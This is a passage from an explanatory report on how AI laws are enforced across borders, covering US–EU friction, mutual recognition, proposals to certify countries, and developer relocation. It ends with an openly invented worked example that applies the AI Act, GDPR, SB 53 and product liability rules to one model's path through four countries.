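GEMA has a better chance of collecting its eventual damages, especially for songs stored in Germany and delivered to listeners there. An American court would decide for itself whether the German court had a fair basis for trying Suno. The German court covered the American training under a rule for collecting societies, which looks weak by that standard. The American court would also consider fair use. In 2007 a federal appeals court in New York held that a French copyright judgment could be unenforceable if American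 law would have protected the same use on free-speech grounds. In the Picasso case, the Californian appeals court decided in 2022 that the use was not fair, so it did not refuse enforcement on that ground. If American judges find that Suno's training was fair use, GEMA will struggle to collect damages for it in the United States.

### American resistance and the European reply

The US government has also tried to deter foreign regulators from acting. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign fines, digital taxes and rules that he considered unfair to American technology companies. In August he threatened further tariffs and limits on chip exports. After the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million in December 2025, the US Trade Representative named European companies that could face restrictions in return, among them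 SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral.

That month the State Department also barred five Europeans from entering the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who oversaw digital rules and helped pass the AI Act. The bans do not directly affect any regulation, but they may influence officials who expect to travel or work in the United States.

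Some American politicians want blocking laws, which forbid courts or companies from giving effect to foreign rules. A 2010 federal statute already bars American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech as well as American law does, or the defendant would have lost under American law too. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for someone in Leipzig and she wins damages in Germany, she will have to meet that test to collect in the United States. The GRANITE Act, proposed in Wyoming in late 2025, would let people there sue foreign governments that try to impose censorship on them. Senator Bill Hagerty's proposed PROTECT USA Act would prohibit certain American companies from complying with foreign rules on checking their supply chains for environmental and social harm.

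A blocking law adds little protection against fines, because American courts already refuse to collect them. A law modelled on Hagerty's bill but aimed at AI rules would be a more serious obstacle, because the AI Office relies on developers' willingness to hand over documents and run tests. A developer forbidden to do so would have to break one country's law or leave its market. Europe's experience suggests that companies would lean towards obeying American law. Since 1996 an EU regulation has forbidden European companies from complying with certain American sanctions, yet many have stopped trading with Iran to protect their American business.

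The Commission has replied that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate business on its territory and that its digital rules are not up for negotiation. It also condemned the visa bans. The EU can retaliate under a law in force since December 2023, which permits tariffs and restrictions on services against a country that uses trade pressure to change EU policy. Member states must approve its use by a large majority, and they did not use it in its first two years.

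In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. It presented the delay as relief for European business, while critics saw a concession to Washington and the large technology companies. Both explanations are plausible, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each mattered. The Commission has not retreated entirely, since it sent formal requests to American AI developers in August 2026.

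### Relying on another country's regulator

A government that cannot enforce its rules abroad may be able to rely on a foreign regulator that can. Aviation has the most developed arrangement. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) examines Boeing's aircraft designs in detail, and under an agreement in force since 2011, its EU counterpart reviews only selected points before accepting the result. The roles are reversed for Airbus.

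Relying on another country's regulator requires trust, which can fail. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, the EU grounded the aircraft a day before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did. Investigations found that the FAA had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing. The EU's agency had kept enough engineers to check the work, so it could do its own review, and it cleared the aircraft in January 2021, two months after the FAA.

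The AI Act already allows something similar. Under Article 39, testing bodies in countries that have an agreement with the EU can assess high-risk systems. The EU has less to recognise for the most powerful models, because no American federal statute requires approval before release and nobody issues a certificate that the EU could accept.

Adequacy decisions in data protection show how countries with different laws can rely on each other's enforcement. In January 2019 the EU and Japan accepted each other's systems as equivalent, after Japan adopted extra rules for data arriving from Europe. Japan's privacy regulator enforces those rules, and it can inspect and fine a company in Japan, which no European authority can do there. A similar arrangement for AI safety would depend on whether the developer's home country has comparable duties and a regulator able to enforce them. It may also be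 hard to sustain, since the EU's data framework with the United States has been challenged repeatedly.

Testing models together requires less agreement between countries. In November 2024 ten members, including the US, the UK, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, founded a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Several of them jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in different languages. Later exercises tested AI agents. The British and American institutes also jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

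Joint tests save the institutes from duplicating work and expose differences in method. They work well for open-weight models, but for closed models the institutes mostly depend on what the developers allow. The institutes also cannot approve or prohibit anything, so a bad result matters only if a regulator somewhere acts on it.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a stronger arrangement in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). States would set up an International AI Organisation to agree on minimum standards and audit how each country regulates its developers. The organisation would certify countries, while national regulators would license and inspect companies. It would therefore not need to send inspectors into private laboratories, which governments would be reluctant to allow.

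Trade restrictions would put pressure on countries to join. Participating countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries. The arrangement draws on the UN's civil aviation organisation, which audits national aviation authorities, and the Financial Action Task Force, which publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering.

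The scheme would address the Clearview problem by giving the home government a reason to discipline the developer. If the government failed to do so, the whole country would risk losing its certificate. A foreign regulator would no longer need to collect its own fine.

In a 2025 paper on four possible institutions for governing frontier AI, Haydn Belfield developed the idea further and relied more heavily on restricting chips. An international agency would certify national rules for the largest training runs, and countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. This is easier to police than a ban on goods made with AI, because only a few companies make the chips, whereas a shirt designed with an uncertified model looks like any other shirt. But it gives little leverage over the United States or over a country that makes its own chips.

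In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold doubt that broad harmonisation will happen. They expect fragmentation, with occasional cooperation among like-minded countries, because they argue that governments now see leadership in AI as too important to accept anyone else's rules. In their view, a wider system would need a consensus that AI threatens humanity, like the one that led to safeguards on nuclear weapons. This is a serious objection to the 2023 proposal, which needs at least the largest markets and chip suppliers to take part.

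Certification can also reward laws that exist mainly on paper. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that countries placed on the money-laundering list criminalised terrorist financing sooner. But Ronald Pol estimated in 2020 that the anti-money-laundering system intercepts only about 0.1% of criminal money. An AI organisation would face the same gap between laws and their effects, since even a conscientious government would find it hard to detect a secret training run.

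### Whether developers move to countries with lenient rules

It makes most sense to certify countries if developers would otherwise set up wherever the rules are weakest. Shipowners have done this for decades by registering vessels in places such as Panama and Liberia, whatever their own nationality. Digital companies should find this even easier because they can serve customers from almost anywhere.

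Yet Lancieri and colleagues describe evasion as relatively rare, even among digital companies. In their account, a government regulates conduct at home, and companies comply, leave or move the activity abroad. The government can then extend its law to foreign conduct, and companies that foresee this have less reason to move. The argument is a model illustrated with examples, and nobody has counted how many developers have relocated.

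Their clearest example of successful avoidance is Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where courts accepted fair use, and then offered the service to Europeans. In their view, developers will have a similar incentive to train outside the EU. The Chinese companies training in Malaysia were likewise avoiding American limits on chips reaching China.

In these cases the rule depended on where an act took place, so moving the act helped. Moving helps much less with rules like the AI Act's, which apply when a company supplies a model in the EU. Large developers unhappy with European rules have more often held products back in Europe, as Apple and Meta did. Apple later released most of its delayed AI features there.

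Stricter safety rules at home have not driven the leading developers away. OpenAI and Anthropic have remained in San Francisco since California's SB 53 took effect, although that law is fairly light, so their staying is weak evidence of how they would respond to a heavy one. Access to chips, staff and investors affects where a large laboratory locates more than a reporting duty does.

Small companies have fewer such ties. PimEyes, which sells face searches to the public, is believed to be registered in Belize, and Solomon's partner IrpiMedia found similar services that operate anonymously from offshore locations and take payment in cryptocurrency. A company that runs an open-weight model needs only a rented server, so it could operate the same way. Developers that never needed to train a large model themselves may therefore be the most able to choose a lenient country.

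## A worked example with one model and four countries

The following case is invented. A company in Austin with an annual turnover of €2 billion trains a language model in Texas using 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The training data includes German songs and articles from an Indian news agency. The company sells access to the model in the United States, including California, and licenses the weights to a health-app firm in Dublin, which has a turnover of €100 million.

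The Dublin firm stores the weights on its own servers in Ireland and fine-tunes them on the records of 200,000 customers, using 3 × 10²⁵ operations. It sends the fine-tuned model to a contractor in Bengaluru for testing. On 10 December 2026 it puts the chatbot on sale in Germany. A month later a user in Leipzig follows its advice on a blood-thinning medicine and spends two weeks in hospital.

### The arithmetic

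| Figure in the case | Legal limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original training: 2 × 10²⁶ | AI Act, systemic risk: 10²⁵ | 20 times the limit |
| Original training: 2 × 10²⁶ | SB 53: 10²⁶ | Twice the limit |
| Fine-tuning: 3 × 10²⁵ | AI Act, new provider: a third of 2 × 10²⁶, about 6.7 × 10²⁵ | 15% of the original, so below the limit |
| Fine-tuning: 3 × 10²⁵ | SB 53: 10²⁶ | 30% of the limit |
| Austin turnover: €2 billion | AI Act fine: 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher | €60 million |
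| Austin turnover: €2 billion | GDPR fine: 4% or €20 million, whichever is higher | €80 million |
| Dublin turnover: €100 million | The same two ceilings | €15 million and €20 million |
| Any large developer | SB 53 penalty | $1 million per violation |

The AI Act's ceiling comes from the European Commission's *Article 101*, in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes that year's amendments. The 10²⁵ threshold predates those amendments. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. The Commission would have to raise the threshold at least 20-fold for the presumption to stop applying to the Austin company's model.

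Only California's legislature can change SB 53's threshold. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature by 1 January 2027 on whether to change the definition of a frontier model. If the legislature doubled the threshold, the Austin company would no longer be covered.

The Dublin firm's customer records could account for only a small part of its 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That total is equivalent to training a trillion-weight model on 5 trillion tokens, at six operations per weight per token. If each customer's record runs to 2,000 tokens, the records contain 400 million tokens, or one in every 12,500 of those 5 trillion. The firm must therefore have trained mostly on other material, such as medical literature and examples it generated itself. Fine-tuning once on the records alone would have taken about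 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/28,000 of the one-third limit.

If the Dublin firm could neither learn nor estimate how much computation the Austin company used, the Commission's substitute limit of a third of 10²⁵, about 3.3 × 10²⁴, would apply. The firm's fine-tuning would be nine times that limit, making the firm the provider of a model with systemic risk. The firm holds the weights, so it can count them and roughly estimate the computation, but a licence clause requiring the Austin company to disclose how much it used would be safer.

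### The songwriters and the news agency

The songwriters can claim that their songs were copied in three countries. The Austin company copied the songs in Texas, so American copyright law governs that claim even if a German court hears it. If the model's weights contain the lyrics, the Dublin firm keeps a copy in Ireland, and Irish law applies to that copy. If the chatbot gives the lyrics to a user in Germany, German law applies to that answer.

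The German claim is the strongest, because the Munich court has twice held the company running a service responsible for its output, although neither ruling is final. A health chatbot is unlikely to recite songs in normal use, so the songwriters would probably have to prompt it themselves to get evidence, as GEMA did in its case against Suno. An Irish court applying the same EU rules on copying might follow the Munich court on memorised lyrics, but it does not have to. The American claim depends on fair use, and only a collecting society could add it to a case in Munich.

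The songwriters would do well to start with the Dublin firm, even though it copied nothing during the original training, because EU law makes a German judgment enforceable in Ireland with little further procedure. They would probably need an American court to collect from the Austin company.

The Delhi High Court's ruling against OpenAI would give the news agency a claim under Indian law against the Austin company for the training itself, but the ruling is under appeal.

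The agency could also sue the contractor. If the weights have memorised its articles, there is a copy in Bengaluru, and the agency doesn't need to argue about where the Austin company's software fetched the text. It would have to persuade an Indian court that weights can be a copy, and it could claim only for the wording of its articles. An Indian court could enforce an order against the contractor directly. The Austin company would lose nothing unless the agency also won against it and found either assets in India or a Texas court willing to enforce the judgment.

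### The injured user

German law governs the Leipzig user's claim under Rome II's product liability rule, because she lives in Germany and the chatbot was on sale there. The Dublin firm counts as the manufacturer because it sold the chatbot under its own name. The user does not have to find out whether the wrong dose came from the Texan training or the Irish fine-tuning, because the firm is responsible for the whole product.

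The new Product Liability Directive applies because the chatbot went on sale after 8 December 2026. If the Dublin firm had launched it on 1 December, her claim would come under the 1985 rules, even though she was injured in January. Those rules do not mention software. Under either set of rules, the firm will cite the Court of Justice's horseradish ruling, which no court has yet applied to a chatbot.

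If she wins, she can collect from the Dublin firm in Ireland. She may also claim against the Austin company as a component maker and try to collect in Texas. The licence between the two companies may determine which of them finally bears the cost, but it cannot reduce what she is owed.

### The customers whose records the firm used

The GDPR clearly covers the fine-tuning, because an Irish company used its customers' data in Ireland. The company needed a legal basis for that use, and a stricter one for health data, whether or not any of the data remained in the model's weights.

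Sending the weights to Bengaluru is a data transfer if they contain personal data. Under the EDPB's test, it is hard to deny that a model fine-tuned on customer records does. If testers could extract details about one customer in 10,000, that would be 20 people, and one is enough to fail the test. The firm therefore needed a Chapter V mechanism, such as standard clauses, before it sent the file.

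Ireland's Data Protection Commission would normally lead the case. It could fine the Dublin firm up to €20 million, because that is higher than 4% of the firm's €100 million turnover. The €80 million ceiling would apply in two cases. The first is if the Austin company broke the GDPR itself, for instance by collecting Europeans' data for a model it already planned to launch in Europe. The second is if the Dublin firm were the Austin company's subsidiary, because the percentage is measured against the whole group's turnover.

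Customers can also sue for compensation. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 per person for loss of control alone over data scraped from Facebook. At that rate, 200,000 customers would be owed €20 million, as much as the maximum fine. Irish courts set their own amounts, and most customers would probably never sue.

### The three regulators

The Austin company became a provider under the AI Act when it supplied the weights to the Dublin firm, before any German had used the chatbot. Its model is above the systemic-risk threshold, so the company had to notify the European Commission, and it could argue when it did so that the model's abilities fell short of the most advanced ones. That argument has some chance, because the threshold dates from 2023 and much larger models now exist. But according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, if the Commission rejects the argument,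 the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so waiting for an answer before complying would be risky.

The AI Office would probably begin with a request for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, reports that in August providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their heavier duties. He also says that the Office has opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models. The Dublin firm could use it if the Austin company withheld the documentation it needs.

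Before the Commission can fine the Austin company, it must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, tell the company its preliminary findings and let the company respond. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If the Austin company refused to pay, the Commission could pursue the licence fees that the Dublin firm owes the Austin company. Complying with the EU AI Act would not protect either company against a GDPR fine, because Article 2(7) of the Act leaves data protection law in place.

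California's SB 53 covers the Austin company as a large developer, and the company's sales to Californians overcome most objections about the law's territorial reach. The company must publish a safety framework and follow it, in addition to providing the release report and the summaries on internal use. Supplying the weights to the Dublin firm also counts as deploying the model, because the statute defines deployment as making a model available to a third party and does not require that party to be in California.

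Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties. If the company failed to publish the framework and the report and missed a year of quarterly summaries, it could owe up to $6 million, assuming a court counted each of the six documents as one violation. The AI Act's ceiling for the same company is €60 million.

SB 53 would not require a report of the Leipzig user's injury. Its reportable incidents are mostly harm from catastrophic risks, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and injuries caused by theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model. In the EU, serious harm to one person's health can be a reportable incident.

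The attorney general has other laws to use against AI companies. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports a subpoena to OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. The office sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (*It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). A similar suit against the Austin company would need a link to Californians, which the company's sales in California might provide.

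The US Commerce Department could take an interest in two movements of the weights, the export from Texas to Dublin and the re-export from Dublin to Bengaluru. Neither needs a licence merely because the file contains a large model's weights, since BIS deleted that category in November 2026. Under the abandoned 2025 rule, the Dublin firm could have relied on the exception for allied countries, but the Bengaluru contractor would have needed a licence that BIS would probably have refused. Commerce could still require a licence by letter at any time, as it did with Anthropic, though the extent of that power is unsettled.

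### The claims side by side

| Claimant | Act and place | Law | Certainty | Who can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Songwriters | Training in Texas | American | Low: fair use is unsettled | American courts; a German court for a collecting society |
| Songwriters | Storage in Ireland, answers in Germany | Irish and German | Fairly high in Germany if the lyrics can be extracted | Irish and German courts, against the Dublin firm |
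| News agency | Access from India; contractor's copy in Bengaluru | Indian | Low: one ruling under appeal, and memorisation needs proof | Indian courts, mainly against the contractor |
| Injured user | Injury in Leipzig | German | High on the choice of law, moderate on liability | German courts, with collection in Ireland |
| Customers | Fine-tuning in Dublin | GDPR | High | Irish data protection authority; courts |
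| Customers | Weights sent to Bengaluru | GDPR, Chapter V | Fairly high: depends on what the weights contain | The same |
| EU AI Office | Weights supplied to Dublin | AI Act | High | European Commission, against assets in the EU |
| California | Training in Texas, sales in California | SB 53 | High | State attorney general |
| US Commerce | Weights leave Texas, then Ireland | US export rules | High that no model-specific licence applies today; low on future letters | Commerce Department |

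### Changing one fact at a time

If the Dublin firm fine-tunes the model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, 40% of the original computation, it becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model under the Commission's indicative test. Because the original model had systemic risk, the firm must notify the Commission and assess the risks of its version. The maximum fine is €15 million, because that is more than 3% of the firm's turnover (€3 million).

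Nothing changes in California. The firm would become a frontier developer there only if it used 10²⁶ operations of its own, half the original computation, and even then its revenue would be too low for the heavier duties to apply. The claims of the injured user and the customers do not change either.

**Open release of the weights.** If the Austin company publishes its original weights, the AI Act's exemptions for open-source models do not apply, because they exclude models with systemic risk. Commerce loses control over the published file. Anyone in Germany who downloads it may be storing a copy of the lyrics there, so the songwriters might be able to sue many more people but would have no practical way to recover every copy.

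The Leipzig user's claim against the Dublin firm is unaffected. The Austin company could try to claim the directive's exemption for free software supplied outside commercial activity, but this would be difficult because it also sells access to the same model.

The customers would be worse off if the Dublin firm published its own version, because if they later asked for their data to be erased, the firm could not remove it from other people's copies.

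If the German sales stop, the Austin company still falls under the AI Act because it has already supplied its model to a business in Dublin. The Dublin firm also remains under the GDPR, even if all its users are in Canada, because it is established in Ireland. The songwriters lose their claim over answers in Germany but keep the one over storage in Ireland.

If the Austin company refuses to license anyone in the EU and clearly excludes use of its model there, the AI Office has no basis for the €60 million fine, and the songwriters' only remaining claim is under American law for the training in Texas. California's duties still apply in full. The news agency's argument about access from India also still applies, because it never depended on where the company sold the model.

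Suppose the Austin company keeps the model for internal use and neither sells nor licenses it. The AI Act then applies only if the company's use of the model falls under the Commission's contestable reading of internal use. SB 53 still requires the framework and the confidential summaries, but not the release report.

The songwriters and the news agency can still complain about the training, but they can no longer prompt the model to show what it memorised, so they would have to get the evidence from the company in court proceedings. Without a Dublin licence, the fine-tuning, the transfer to India and the user's injury would not happen. Commerce could still send a letter restricting the model, and the letter might also cover the company's foreign engineers in Austin.

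### Mistakes the case exposes

- Comparing the Dublin firm's 3 × 10²⁵ operations with 10²⁵ and concluding that it is a provider with systemic risk. For someone who modifies a model whose computation is known, the relevant limit is a third of that computation.
- Calculating the Dublin firm's GDPR fine from the Austin company's turnover. The two are separate companies, so the ceiling is €20 million and not €80 million.
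- Treating 3% or 4% as the maximum for a small company. The fixed amounts allow fines of 15% and 20% of the Dublin firm's turnover.
- Looking for a GDPR transfer when the weights travel from Texas to Dublin, and not when they go on to Bengaluru.
- Assuming that the place of training decides every claim. It decides little for the Leipzig user or the customers, and a great deal for the songwriters' claim over the training.
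- Using the date of the injury to choose between the old and new product liability rules.
- Relying on the rescinded 2025 export rule because the model exceeds 10²⁶ operations.
- Expecting a regulator's fine to compensate the injured user. None of the €60 million would go to her, so she has to bring her own claim.
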